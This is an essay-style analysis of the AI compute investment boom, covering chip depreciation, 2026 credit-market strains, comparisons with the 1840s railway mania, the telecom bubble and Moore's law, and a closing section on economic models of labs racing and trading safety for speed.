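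DeMarzo and colleagues find that this overinvestment grows with the technology's risk, whereas in the simple model of waiting, risk makes a firm hold back. So if scaling laws make progress more predictable, they weaken this motive for investing and strengthen the others. This motive may apply better to fund managers and bank executives than to engineers. Storm (2025) recounts in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* that the head of Goldman Sachs voiced worries about an AI bubble in November 2025, and that days later the bank formed a new team to finance AI infrastructure.

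### How long chips earn money

The cost of overbuilding depends on how long the capacity lasts. A ship lasts about 25 years, so a surplus of ships can depress prices for many years. Chips lose value much faster. If owners order nothing and demand stays flat, capacity that wears out at 25% a year shrinks from 17 gigawatts to 14 in about eight months. At 4% a year, the same decline takes almost five years. A glut of chips would therefore probably be short, but their owners would have little time to earn their money back.

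Storm thinks specialised AI chips may become economically obsolete within two or three years. Others expect them to last longer, and both may be right, because a chip's useful life depends on the market. An owner keeps an old chip running as long as its rent exceeds the cost of power and upkeep, even if the owner will never recover the purchase price. Customers rent old chips during a shortage because they can't get new ones, but old chips are the first to go unused when there is a glut.

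Lenders have to guess how quickly chips will lose value. Suppose a company borrows $50 billion to buy chips and repays it in five equal annual instalments. After two years it still owes $30 billion. The chips would then be worth $28 billion, nearly enough to cover the debt, if they lost 25% of their value each year, but only $12.5 billion if they lost half each year. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that a data centre's economic life may be shorter than the life of its financing, particularly if chips change quickly or demand moves elsewhere.

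Long leases create another mismatch. CoreWeave leases data centres for 15 years or more but rents their capacity to customers for shorter terms, as Parekh notes. According to 董, some companies created to buy chips fund leases of 15 to 19 years with short-term bank loans, which they will have to refinance between 2028 and 2032. Such a company can fail if lenders refuse to refinance its loans when they come due, even if demand is strong over the whole lease.

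### Shortage now, glut later

There is good evidence of a shortage in 2026. Klein describes tight supplies of AI chips and memory. He puts the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter, three times the rate at the start of 2025. These companies would be unlikely to add capacity so quickly if they were struggling to rent out what they had.

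Electricity is scarce too. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports waits of more than five years for a grid connection in some regions and of four to seven years for new gas turbines. It calculates that a private direct-current system of solar panels and batteries is the best of the modelled options in 85% of American locations. This system is rarely the cheapest source of power, but it lets a data center open sooner, and the extra months of computing are worth more than the money a cheaper source would save. In a glut those months would be worth much less, and the owner would be left with expensive power.

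Utilities aren't closing the gap quickly. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, recently raised its forecast of demand for 2028–29 by about 2 gigawatts, mostly because of data centres. Crosier and colleagues report that its July 2026 auction attracted only about half a gigawatt of new supply for that year.

Such delays make an immediate glut less likely because they limit how much data-centre capacity can open at once. But they also prolong the period when companies see high prices and keep ordering. A company may receive chips before it has power for them, and the chips then lose value in storage. According to Parekh, the cloud company Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips online in August 2026 and planned nearly 500,000. He also cites a count of at least 47 large data-centre projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked during the year.

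A shortage today could still be followed by a glut in 2028. In the example with four companies, the first two years look like a severe shortage, which leads to the orders that cause the glut. Whether demand will last depends on who is paying for the compute. Businesses that save more by using compute than they spend on it are likely to keep buying it, but a lab that rents compute with investors' money can continue only while investors keep funding it. Storm calls some of these deals circular, because companies invest in their own customers, as Amazon does in Anthropic.

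Figures on how busy the chips are would be a weak measure of excess capacity, because a lab that lacks customers can keep its chips fully used by running experiments that bring in no revenue. Power consumption is also a rough guide, since the machines in a large training run draw on average only 70–80% of their rated maximum, according to Newkirk and colleagues. Rents on new contracts for existing chips would be a better indicator, because they would fall as soon as owners had to compete for customers.

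Revenue remains small next to the cost of the capital. To cover 25% depreciation and return 15%, all of the hyperscalers' AI capital would have to earn about $670 billion a year by the end of 2027, including about $420 billion on what they have added since 2022. The total is roughly ten times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. People who expect a shortage and people who expect a glut accept the same figures but disagree about the next two years. The first group points to how fast Anthropic's revenue has multiplied, and the second to how much its growth slowed that quarter.

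### Storm's case that scaling must fail

Storm goes further than predicting a temporary glut. He argued in December 2025 that the strategy of scaling must fail and that the investment bubble will burst. He gives four reasons:

1. Customers won't pay enough to justify more than $5 trillion of data centres by 2030. Competition will push prices down, while the cost of running the models rises faster than revenue.
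2. AI companies will have to borrow enormous sums against chips that soon become obsolete.
3. Shortages of workers, materials and grid connections will make it impossible to build so much so quickly. The time needed for a large data centre could grow from about two years to seven or more.
4. Larger language models will stay unreliable, because they match patterns in text and lack a sound model of the world. Adding data and chips already brings diminishing returns.

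The fourth reason has held up least well. Scaling laws predict diminishing returns, so finding them doesn't show that scaling has failed. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that using more compute in initial training still improved models, and that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's loss has since fallen much faster than before. Storm accepts that specialised tools, including those that write code, are already useful and likely to pay off. But the labs' general models now write a great deal of code, so it is hard to maintain his distinction between specialised tools that pay off and general models that don't. He could still be right about the future, since Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or level off by 2030, for instance because data or energy runs short.

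Storm's claim about running costs also looks weak, at least for Anthropic. Compute for serving customers took only about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. But compute for research cost four times as much, and Anthropic can't stop paying for it without falling behind. The strongest part of Storm's case is the question of whether revenue will cover all this spending, which is still unanswered.

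The shortages in Storm's third reason are real, but they partly undercut his first. If companies can't build most of the planned data centres, they won't flood the market with unwanted capacity. Storm could answer that they would still lose money on projects that open late, but those losses would come from poor planning and would be little evidence about whether bigger models are worth having. His second reason, about debt, doesn't depend on the quality of the models either, and within a year lenders had begun to share some of his worries.

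### The credit markets in autumn 2026

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in October 2025 that a sharp fall in share prices was becoming more likely and that AI companies' valuations looked stretched. That December it added that such a fall could cause losses for lenders, because AI companies' links with credit markets were growing. The first clear strains in the debt markets came in autumn 2026.

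In September 2026, fund managers expected the big AI companies to repay their debt but wanted better terms because so many more bonds were coming, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to sell $420 billion of bonds in 2027, 60% more than in 2026. Alphabet had to offer a large concession to complete a sale in August, while investors competed for the bonds of drug companies and insurers. Parekh puts worldwide sales of AI debt at $113 billion in June and $23 billion in September.

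Weaker borrowers were hit much harder in October. CoreWeave's bonds fell for a second day on 14 October, pushing their yield above 15%, and its shares lost about 15.5% (Phillips and Peck, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, 2026). A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price, so it rises when the price falls. The same bonds had yielded 9.675% when CoreWeave sold them in June (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026).

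Some of the rise had nothing to do with AI. Inflation was higher than expected, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5.3%. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026) reports that the average yield on bonds from risky companies reached 8.41%, an 18-month high. But the rise was more than five percentage points in four months, far too much for general interest rates to explain. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that the market was misunderstanding the company, and the shares later recovered somewhat.

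A higher yield doesn't increase what CoreWeave pays on bonds it has already sold. According to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), about 96% of its debt costs around 7%, because most of the customers backing it have excellent credit ratings. For new bonds without such backing, investors want 15% to 16%. Suppose again that chips earn 40% of their price each year and lose 25% to wear. A company that borrows the whole price at 7% makes a yearly profit of 8% of the price. At 15% it makes no profit, even though rents haven't fallen.

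Larger companies were also under strain. Lenders can insure themselves against a borrower's default with a credit default swap. In October, the annual price of this insurance for Oracle reached a record 2.61% of the debt insured, which implies a more than 20% chance that Oracle will default within five years. The price for SpaceX had risen from about 1.1% in June to 1.97%. The true chance of default is probably lower than these prices imply, because sellers also charge for bearing the risk.

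Yet companies could still borrow. AI companies and their suppliers were seeking more than $150 billion for chips within about a week, according to 董, partly from private lenders and through separate companies that keep the debt off their balance sheets. *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that total corporate bond sales reached a record in the same month. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, warned clients that credit problems could affect even the technology giants, because they use their own balance sheets to support so many projects. It didn't predict an imminent credit crunch, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026).

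Commentators disagreed about how serious this was. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, described growing fear and exasperation among lenders, and Mills (2026), in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, thought Wall Street was reaching its limit. Ma (2026), in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*, found investors divided over whether this was another false alarm. The prices suggest that lenders had become much choosier but hadn't stopped lending. Companies with strong cash flow or guaranteed customers could still borrow, while those that had to borrow before finding customers paid far more.

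### From a missed forecast to slower growth in compute

Purchases of new compute could start to fall while demand for AI is still rising. Suppose companies have 200 units of compute, up from 100 a year earlier, and a quarter of their stock wears out each year. To go from 100 to 200, they had to buy 125 units, of which 25 replaced worn-out chips. If demand now grows by only 20%, they need 240 units, so they should buy 40 to expand and 50 to replace worn-out chips, or 90 in total. Chipmakers then sell 28% less than the year before, even though customers are using 20% more compute.

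The drop is much larger if the companies have already ordered for another doubling. They then have 400 units when customers want 240. After a year of wear they still have 300. If demand grows by another 20%, customers want 288, so the companies don't need to buy any chips that year.

Lenders would probably react before the surplus arrived. If a large lab reported disappointing revenue, they would ask for higher interest from every company that depended on it. SB Energy, a developer that has not yet completed a data centre, is one of the exposed companies. Parekh reports that it needs $174 billion to fulfil contracts worth $430 billion, mostly with OpenAI, and that it has put its sale of shares on hold. If such a developer can't raise the money, it cancels its orders for chips and equipment, and its suppliers have to revise their plans.

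When more capacity opens than customers want, owners with fixed debts would rather rent out their chips at low prices than leave them idle, so they undercut each other. Lower rents reduce the value of the chips, and companies have to record that loss in their accounts as a writedown. A writedown uses no cash, but it can lead lenders to refuse to renew loans secured by the chips.

Bankruptcy doesn't remove the surplus either. If a new owner pays $15 billion for chips that cost the old owner $50 billion, it needs to earn only $6 billion a year from them instead of $20 billion. It can then charge less than competitors who paid full price, and some of them may fail in turn. Storm expects the losses to reach pension funds, energy and construction companies, and workers. How far they would spread depends on how much of the debt is guaranteed by companies that can afford to pay.

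Total compute would keep growing for a while, because companies usually finish data centres that are nearly complete. Growth would then slow sharply. If a quarter of the stock wears out each year, a company that doubles its compute annually has to buy new compute equal to 125% of its existing stock each year. Halving that rate would reduce its growth to 37.5% a year, and cutting it by 80% would stop growth entirely.

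The labs' models would improve less as a result. By the Chinchilla formula, tripling training compute lowers the reducible loss by about 16%. A lab that had planned to triple its compute in each of two years but had to keep it flat would forgo a reduction of about 29%. Better algorithms could make up some of the difference, though researchers also need compute to find them.

Some organizations could get more compute in a slump. If the price of renting compute fell by half, a university or a lab with cash and few long contracts could run twice as many experiments on the same budget. A lab that had committed to years of payments at the old price, as Anthropic has, would gain much less. A slump could therefore narrow the gap between the largest labs and the rest while slowing the growth of the largest training runs.

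### Weak technology, bad timing or lack of money

The effects of a slump would last for different lengths of time depending on its cause.

| Cause | What happens to demand and rents | What happens to compute afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weak technology | Customers won't pay for better models, and rents stay low | Companies don't replace many of their chips |
| Bad timing | Use keeps rising, but rents fall because capacity came too early | Growth resumes once demand catches up |
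| Lack of money | Use and rents stay high, but builders can't borrow | The shortage gets worse until richer companies take over the projects |

Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), in *Herding Through Booms and Busts*, model a slump caused by weak technology. Each investor has some private information about a new technology and sees how much others invest. If their first impressions are too optimistic, they invest heavily, and each takes the others' investment as further evidence that the technology is good. They then invest even more, until they discover their mistake. This can happen to rational investors, because each learns something from the others' behaviour but can't see the information behind it. If AI companies all rely on the same early results, their large budgets are weaker evidence for scaling than they appear.

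Bad timing can cause a slump even if investors are right about the technology. If revenue arrives in 2030 but the debts are due in 2028, the owners of the data centres may lose them even if the models perform as well as forecast. New owners could then use the same buildings profitably. But the chips would be old by then, so AI capacity would lose more of its value during a long delay than ships would.

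The events of autumn 2026 look most like a shortage of money made worse by doubts about timing. Borrowing became more expensive while chips were still scarce, and Parekh says lenders worried that revenue would arrive later than they had assumed, not that AI would fail to work. If he is right, tighter lending makes a glut less likely, because projects that can't get loans don't add capacity.

One cause of a slump can also lead to another. A lab that can't finance its next training run will improve its models more slowly, and outsiders may take this as proof that scaling has stopped working. To judge whether it has, they would have to compare the lab's results with the compute it used, not the compute it had planned to buy. Lenders who can't make that comparison may lend even less, which would lead to more disappointing models and seem to justify their caution.

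## Earlier booms built on a forecast of growth

Investors have staked large sums on forecasts of rapid growth before. In the 1840s, British investors expected railway revenue to rise about tenfold in six years. In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid cable for internet traffic that they thought was doubling every hundred days. Both forecasts were far too high. Chip makers have planned for decades around a forecast of their own technical progress. That forecast largely came true, but they have still had repeated gluts. The technology worked in all three cases, so these cases are better evidence about bad timing and too little demand than about what happens when a technology disappoints.

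### British railways in the 1840s

In 1845, Britain's roughly 2,400 miles of railway earned about £6 million a year. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, calculates that investors were in effect counting on £60 million by 1850 or 1852, based on the network they expected and the profits they hoped for. Revenue would have had to grow about 47% a year and reach more than a tenth of the country's GDP. It actually grew 14% a year and reached £15 million in 1852.

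The hope had some basis. Railway revenue had already grown about tenfold after a smaller boom in the 1830s, and enthusiasts were right about how large the network could become. They expected 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, but the network peaked at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s.

Promoters also employed "traffic takers", who counted the passengers and goods already moving by road and canal to estimate what a railway would earn. Odlyzko found that these estimates were remarkably accurate for the lines of the 1830s but failed badly in the 1840s. One weakness was that the method didn't account for competition between railways. The estimate for each of three competing lines might be sensible if only that line opened, but the three couldn't all carry the same travellers.

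Parliament approved 805 miles of new railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Share prices peaked in August 1845, but construction spending kept rising until 1847, when it reached £43.9 million, which was 7.3% of GDP and more than twice Britain's military spending. Even in 1850 companies were spending more than in any year before 1845, because they would rather finish half-built lines for a small return than abandon them for nothing. Record spending in 1847 was therefore not evidence that investors were still confident.

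Almost all the money came from private investors. People who understood business put up a great deal of it, though popular accounts describe many of the investors as naive. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, examined lists of the people who subscribed for shares in new railways. Merchants supplied 31% of the capital, while women and clergymen supplied only 1.2%. The top 4% of subscribers supplied half. Railway directors and other insiders did no better than other experienced investors. The list for the peak of the boom leaves out anyone who subscribed less than £2,000, and subscribers could sell their shares to less experienced buyers. Even so, experienced investors supplied enough of the money that ignorance alone can't explain the losses.

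Subscribers to railway shares paid a deposit of about 10% and owed the rest in instalments. An investor could secure a £50 share with £5. If the share's full value rose to £55, the investor had doubled the £5, but the company could still demand the other £45. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that this arrangement amplified the boom by letting investors finance many schemes at once, and that the later demands for payment pushed prices down. A lab's long-term contract for compute is similar in one respect, since the lab secures capacity now and has to find most of the money later.

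The new railway lines cost more and earned less than forecast. According to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), promoters promised on average that a mile of line would cost £20,000 to build and bring in £2,000 a year. The lines cost 50–100% more and brought in about £1,000–1,500. At the midpoints of these ranges, yearly revenue was 3.6% of the construction cost instead of 10%, and the companies still had to pay for coal, wages and repairs. Each estimate was off by at most a factor of two, but the errors multiplied. Errors in forecasting each step from compute to profit could multiply in the same way.

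The promoters of the East Anglian Railway expected a yearly profit of 7.7% on the cost of construction. Each mile cost slightly more than twice their estimate, and even in 1855 revenue before expenses was less than 4% of the construction cost. Many people blamed results like these on fraud, especially by George Hudson, a railway magnate who had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. Odlyzko argues that false accounts hid the poor returns for a while but didn't cause them.

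An index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Older, profitable railways suffered too, because they had built branches and bought other lines. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, reports that receipts at the ten largest railways rose by 44% between 1847 and 1850. Their mileage rose by 110%, so receipts per mile fell by about a third. Across the industry, revenue per mile didn't regain its 1845 level until 1856.

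The investors left behind a national but wasteful rail network. Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planning would probably have produced an even less efficient one, because few people at the time had correct ideas about economic growth.

Odlyzko and Campbell disagree about how rational the investors were. Odlyzko thinks they could have foreseen the crash with widely available information and ordinary arithmetic. Campbell finds that share prices predicted dividends fairly well over the next few years but not beyond. After allowing for this short-term growth, he finds that investors seem to have valued railways in line with other companies. They could both be right, because an investor can forecast next year's dividend well without adding up everyone's plans and asking who will pay for them. Sceptics had also warned about the 1830s boom, but it ended well for investors, which probably made later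 warnings easier to ignore.

### American telecoms, 1996–2002

Internet traffic in the United States doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996. From 1997 it roughly doubled every year, according to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, written in about 2001. But people kept quoting the old rate. *off-topic* (Odlyzko, 2010), a post to a network engineers' mailing list, quotes an April 1998 US Department of Commerce paper that gave the rate as doubling every 100 days. The paper's source was UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, was still telling analysts that traffic doubled every three or four months. He concluded that within a few years the country's fibre couldn't possibly meet demand.

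Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows almost 160-fold in two years, while traffic that doubles every year grows fourfold. A company that spent two years building a network for the faster rate would have about 40 times the capacity it needed if traffic grew at the slower rate.

Simple arithmetic could have exposed the error. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have averaged about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night, for each internet user in the world. Most users had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits a second.

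Some of the confusion came from treating capacity as traffic. According to Odlyzko, UUNET's claims between 1998 and 2000 seem to have been almost entirely about capacity. At the end of 2000 its chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity was growing eightfold. Investors who heard only the larger number could mistake new capacity for customer demand. AI investors would make the same mistake if they took hyperscalers' chip orders as proof of demand for AI.

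The telecom boom had other causes besides a bad forecast. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes it to changes in technology and regulation, which also made the market's future very hard to predict. For example, a 1996 law opened local telephone markets to new competitors.

Telecoms companies spent more than $100 billion on fibre over about five years, equal to around 1% of one year's GDP, according to ComSoc Techblog's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure*. Level 3 alone was spending about $110 million a week. Total telecoms investment, including fibre, peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in a single year.

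Shareholders and lenders lost heavily. Noam (2006) puts the telecom industry's debt at over $1 trillion worldwide and the fall in its share values at $4 trillion. Companies halved their investment, equipment makers collapsed and research shrank severely. WorldCom, which owned UUNET, went bankrupt, as did Global Crossing, another large network builder. Level 3 survived, but its shares lost 95% of their value. The industry stabilised in 2004.

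*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) cites an estimate that 85–95% of the fibre was unused at the peak, and much of it stayed idle for more than a decade, until video streaming and other new uses absorbed it. The share of idle fibre overstates the waste, because extra strands cost little compared with digging the trench. New equipment also let each strand carry far more traffic, so even a company that forecast traffic correctly could have laid too much fibre. By 2003 bandwidth was so cheap that new companies could build services that would have cost too much to run before the crash.

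Some spare capacity was also useful. On a link between Switzerland's academic network and the United States, traffic grew about 20-fold between May 1996 and February 2001, while capacity grew about 100-fold. Odlyzko argued that users cared more about fast responses than about keeping cables full. He also noted that fast growth makes long contracts unsuitable even when the forecast is right. Companies sold capacity on undersea cables under 25-year contracts, but a customer whose traffic doubles every year needs eight times as much capacity after three years.

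### Moore's law and the chip makers' roadmaps

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling about every year. He expected this to continue for a decade, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Apple's M1 chip, released in 2020, had 16 billion, which works out to an average of one doubling every 2.2 years.

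Moore's law, like a scaling law, is a trend fitted to data and doesn't follow from physics. But chip makers could help make it true, because it describes what they achieve. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials and test equipment from different companies, and none of them wants to pay for its part years before the others are ready. In the early 1990s the American industry began to publish shared roadmaps, which set out what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve over the next fifteen years and marked the problems nobody yet knew how to solve. By the end of the decade the roadmap was international. It gave a lens maker some confidence that if it invested in the next generation, the makers of materials and test equipment would be doing the same.

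A roadmap of this kind couldn't have rescued the railway investors, because railway companies could agree on when to open their lines but couldn't make people travel. Scaling laws are closer to Moore's law, because labs can train the larger models that the formulas describe. A forecast of AI revenue is closer to the railway investors' £60 million figure, because it also depends on customer demand.

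Chip makers kept competing under the roadmap, which gave each of them a date to beat. In the late 1990s they began introducing a new generation about every two years instead of about every three, faster than the 1994 roadmap had planned.

It also didn't prevent gluts, because a company could know how many transistors would fit on a chip without knowing how many chips it could sell. Worldwide chip sales fell 32%, from $204 billion in 2000 to $139 billion in 2001, partly because telecoms companies had stopped buying equipment. Sales didn't pass their 2000 level until 2004, although transistors kept shrinking on schedule. Sales also fell in 1985, 1996, 2009, 2019 and 2023, among other years. Makers of memory chips have suffered most, because one company's chips can replace another's and factories cost so much that their owners keep them running even when prices are very low.

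Moore's law also didn't predict which companies would profit. About two dozen companies could make the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, but only three could by 2020, because each generation of factory cost more than the last. An investor could be right about Moore's law for twenty years and still lose money on a company that fell behind. Chips kept gaining transistors after about 2005, but smaller transistors no longer brought much higher clock speeds.

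### Size, debt and recovery

| Boom | Peak yearly investment, % of GDP | How long the assets last | Main source of money | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 7.3 (1847) | Decades | Shares paid for in instalments | Revenue per mile back at its 1845 level in 1856 |
| US telecoms | about 1.5 | Decades for fibre | Shares and heavy borrowing | Industry stable in 2004, but much fibre idle for over a decade |
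| Chip making | about 0.6 (2000) | Years for equipment, decades for buildings | Mostly company profits | Sales above their 2000 level in 2004 |
| AI | about 2.5 (2026) | Years for chips, decades for buildings and power lines | Company profits and growing debt | Not applicable |

The railway figures come from Odlyzko, and the telecoms and AI shares are based on Wachter and Wachter. The chip-making share is as rough as the AI share, since it compares about $60 billion of worldwide spending with American GDP.

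By this measure, the AI boom is larger than the telecoms boom but much smaller than the railway boom. The same is true of total spending over several years. British railway companies invested £158 million between 1845 and 1850, or about 28% of one year's GDP. The five largest AI builders' spending from 2024 to 2027, including forecasts, comes to about 8% of one year's American GDP.

Debt seems to have affected how the booms ended. Railway investors had already promised most of the money, so construction declined slowly while shareholders absorbed the losses. The telecoms companies depended more on lenders, and their investment collapsed within a couple of years. An AI slump could follow either pattern, because the largest builders can draw on profits from other businesses while smaller ones depend on credit.

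### Two theories of technology booms

The economist Carlota Perez argues in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that such crashes are a normal stage in the spread of a major technology. She describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s and divides each into two periods. During installation, financiers invest heavily in the new technology until share prices no longer reflect its earnings, and a crash follows. During deployment, companies and governments reorganise around infrastructure that is now cheap and plentiful, and the benefits spread through the economy. The railway and internet booms both fit this account.

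Goswami applies Perez's account to AI and calls the current investment a productive bubble, because the infrastructure is likely to outlast many of the firms paying for it. On this view, whether today's investments pay off depends mainly on how quickly organisations adopt AI.

Perez doesn't say when a crash will come or how large it will be, so her account is hard to use as a forecast. Her two periods also don't fit the history neatly. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, describes a little-known boom that added about as much track as the one in the 1840s, but came well into the period that Perez counts as deployment. It is also unclear where AI fits. Perez has argued that it is part of the computing revolution that began in the 1970s, whose great crash came in 2000. If so, her account gives no particular reason to expect another crash of the same kind, whereas if AI is a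 new revolution, her account implies that the crash is still to come.

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi offer a different explanation in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009). They show that share prices can rise and then fall sharply even if investors make no mistakes. While a new technology is small, its failure would hurt few people, so investors don't demand much extra return for holding its shares. Once the whole economy is likely to adopt the technology, its failure would hurt almost everyone, so investors demand a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay.

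Suppose investors expect a share to pay $10 a year forever and require an 8% return, which makes the share worth $125. Good news about the technology then raises the expected payment to $12, but wide adoption raises the required return to 12%. The share is now worth $100, or 20% less, even though the company's prospects have improved.

In their model, a boom and crash look like a bubble only afterwards. Suppose ten technologies look equally promising, and investors price all of them fairly. Nine disappoint, and people forget them. The tenth has a run of unexpectedly good news, so its shares soar, then fall when the technology's adoption makes them riskier. A historian who studies only technologies that changed the economy will keep finding this pattern, though nobody could have profited by predicting it.

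Pástor and Veronesi found support for their model in American railroads before 1861 and in internet shares between 1992 and 2005. But Campbell and Turner (2010), in *The Greatest Bubble in History*, tested it on daily British railway share prices from 1843 to 1850 and found little evidence for it. The model is also about share prices, and a higher required return can't explain why each mile of British railway earned a third less or why so much American fibre lay idle. Those companies had built too much for the demand at the time, even if investors had priced their shares rationally.

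### How AI differs

The main difference is that AI chips age faster than railways or fibre. Analysts expect most AI chips to be useful for three to five years, according to ComSoc Techblog. Railway revenue per mile took eleven years to recover, and much of the fibre went unused for about as long. If demand for AI took eleven years to arrive, few chips installed in 2026 would still be worth running, and AI companies would have to buy most of their computing capacity again. This weakens Goswami's comparison with railways and fibre.

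The largest AI builders are also profitable, unlike many of the companies that laid fibre. Goswami thinks OpenAI and Anthropic, which have depended on outside investors, are more like the telecoms companies that borrowed heavily. Profits from other businesses make Amazon or Google unlikely to go bankrupt, but they don't guarantee a good return on data centres. Britain's established railways were profitable in 1845, but expansion still cut their dividends. The largest AI builders' advantage is also shrinking as capital spending takes up more of their cash.

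AI might also speed up its own improvement in a way that railways and fibre could not. A model that does useful research gives its owner a reason to use more compute even without more customers. Chip making has had a milder version of this feedback for decades, because engineers design each generation of chips on computers built with the previous one, but the industry still had gluts. Faster improvement could make a glut worse. Better equipment increased the capacity of fibre already in the ground, and better algorithms could let existing chips serve many more customers. Owners of compute would then benefit only if demand for AI grew faster than the compute needed for each task fell.

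AI companies also need a smaller share of the economy than the railway investors did. The hyperscalers' AI capital would have to earn $670 billion a year by the end of 2027. That is about 2% of American GDP, and the hyperscalers have customers around the world, whereas the railway investors were counting on more than 10% of British GDP. The AI target is still demanding because it is due within about a year, excludes running costs and will rise if building continues.

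### What a few famous cases cannot show

We can't infer from these examples how often such booms end badly, because people remember booms that ended in a spectacular crash. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes the British railway boom of the 1830s as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. It was about half the size of the boom that followed, yet few histories of bubbles mention it. If half of all such booms ended in a crash, three chosen at random would all have crashed only one time in eight, but writers who look for famous crashes will find three much more easily.

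The opposite mistake, building too little, attracts even less attention. In the early 1980s, the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T to expect about 800,000 mobile phone subscribers in the United States by 2000, but there were more than 100 million. A company that relied on that forecast would have missed an enormous market, but it would have left no idle equipment or bondholder losses for historians to study.

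The cases aren't independent. Railway successes in the 1830s encouraged investors in the 1840s, and the telecoms crash helped cause the chip slump of 2001. We also can't tell from history what would have happened without the booms. Britain might have built a cheaper railway network more slowly, or never built many of the lines.

People can correctly identify a bubble without knowing when it will burst. In a December 1996 speech, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, asked whether "irrational exuberance" was inflating share prices. As Goswami notes, investors who sold straight away missed more than three years of gains. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000 and then fell by 78%, to below its level at the time of Greenspan's speech. A telecoms company that had stopped building in 1996 would have lost customers to rivals for years before anyone could see it had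 been right.

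## How racing changes the resources given to safety

When railway and telecoms companies built too early, the losses fell mostly on their own shareholders and lenders. A lab that hurries may also endanger people who never invested in it, because the compute and researchers it uses to move faster can't also be used to make its systems safer. Economists and AI researchers have built several models of this choice between speed and safety. The models can represent belief in scaling as a larger prize, more speed from each unit of compute, or greater certainty about what rivals can do, and not all three reduce safety.

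### Winning by taking risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

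A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers s by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth e × s. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has only added risk. At the best safety level the gain and the cost are equal:

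e × s/μ = 1/n, and so s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When μ and e both equal 1, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the safety level they choose from 0.5 to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

What the teams know about each other also matters. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ at 2 and e at 1.

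| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team knows exactly how close its nearest rival is. When e is 1, it can maintain a safety level equal to its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster.

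This certainty about rivals is the parameter closest to belief in scaling. A lab that trusts a scaling law can use a competitor's data centres to estimate how capable the competitor's next model will be, which moves the race towards the bottom row of the table. The belief may also change μ, which measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. If labs with similar budgets build similarly capable models, small cuts to safety are more likely to decide the winner. A lab with far more compute than the others can win without such cuts.

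Better information can also make a race safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that public knowledge of capabilities makes a race less risky than private knowledge, unless a small lead is enough to win. Competitors may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. The effect of a trusted scaling law on safety therefore depends on how evenly the labs are matched.

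### More competitors

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model an industry in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. They find that spreading the industry's resources over more firms shifts more of the total to speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for a firm, yet the firms still race.

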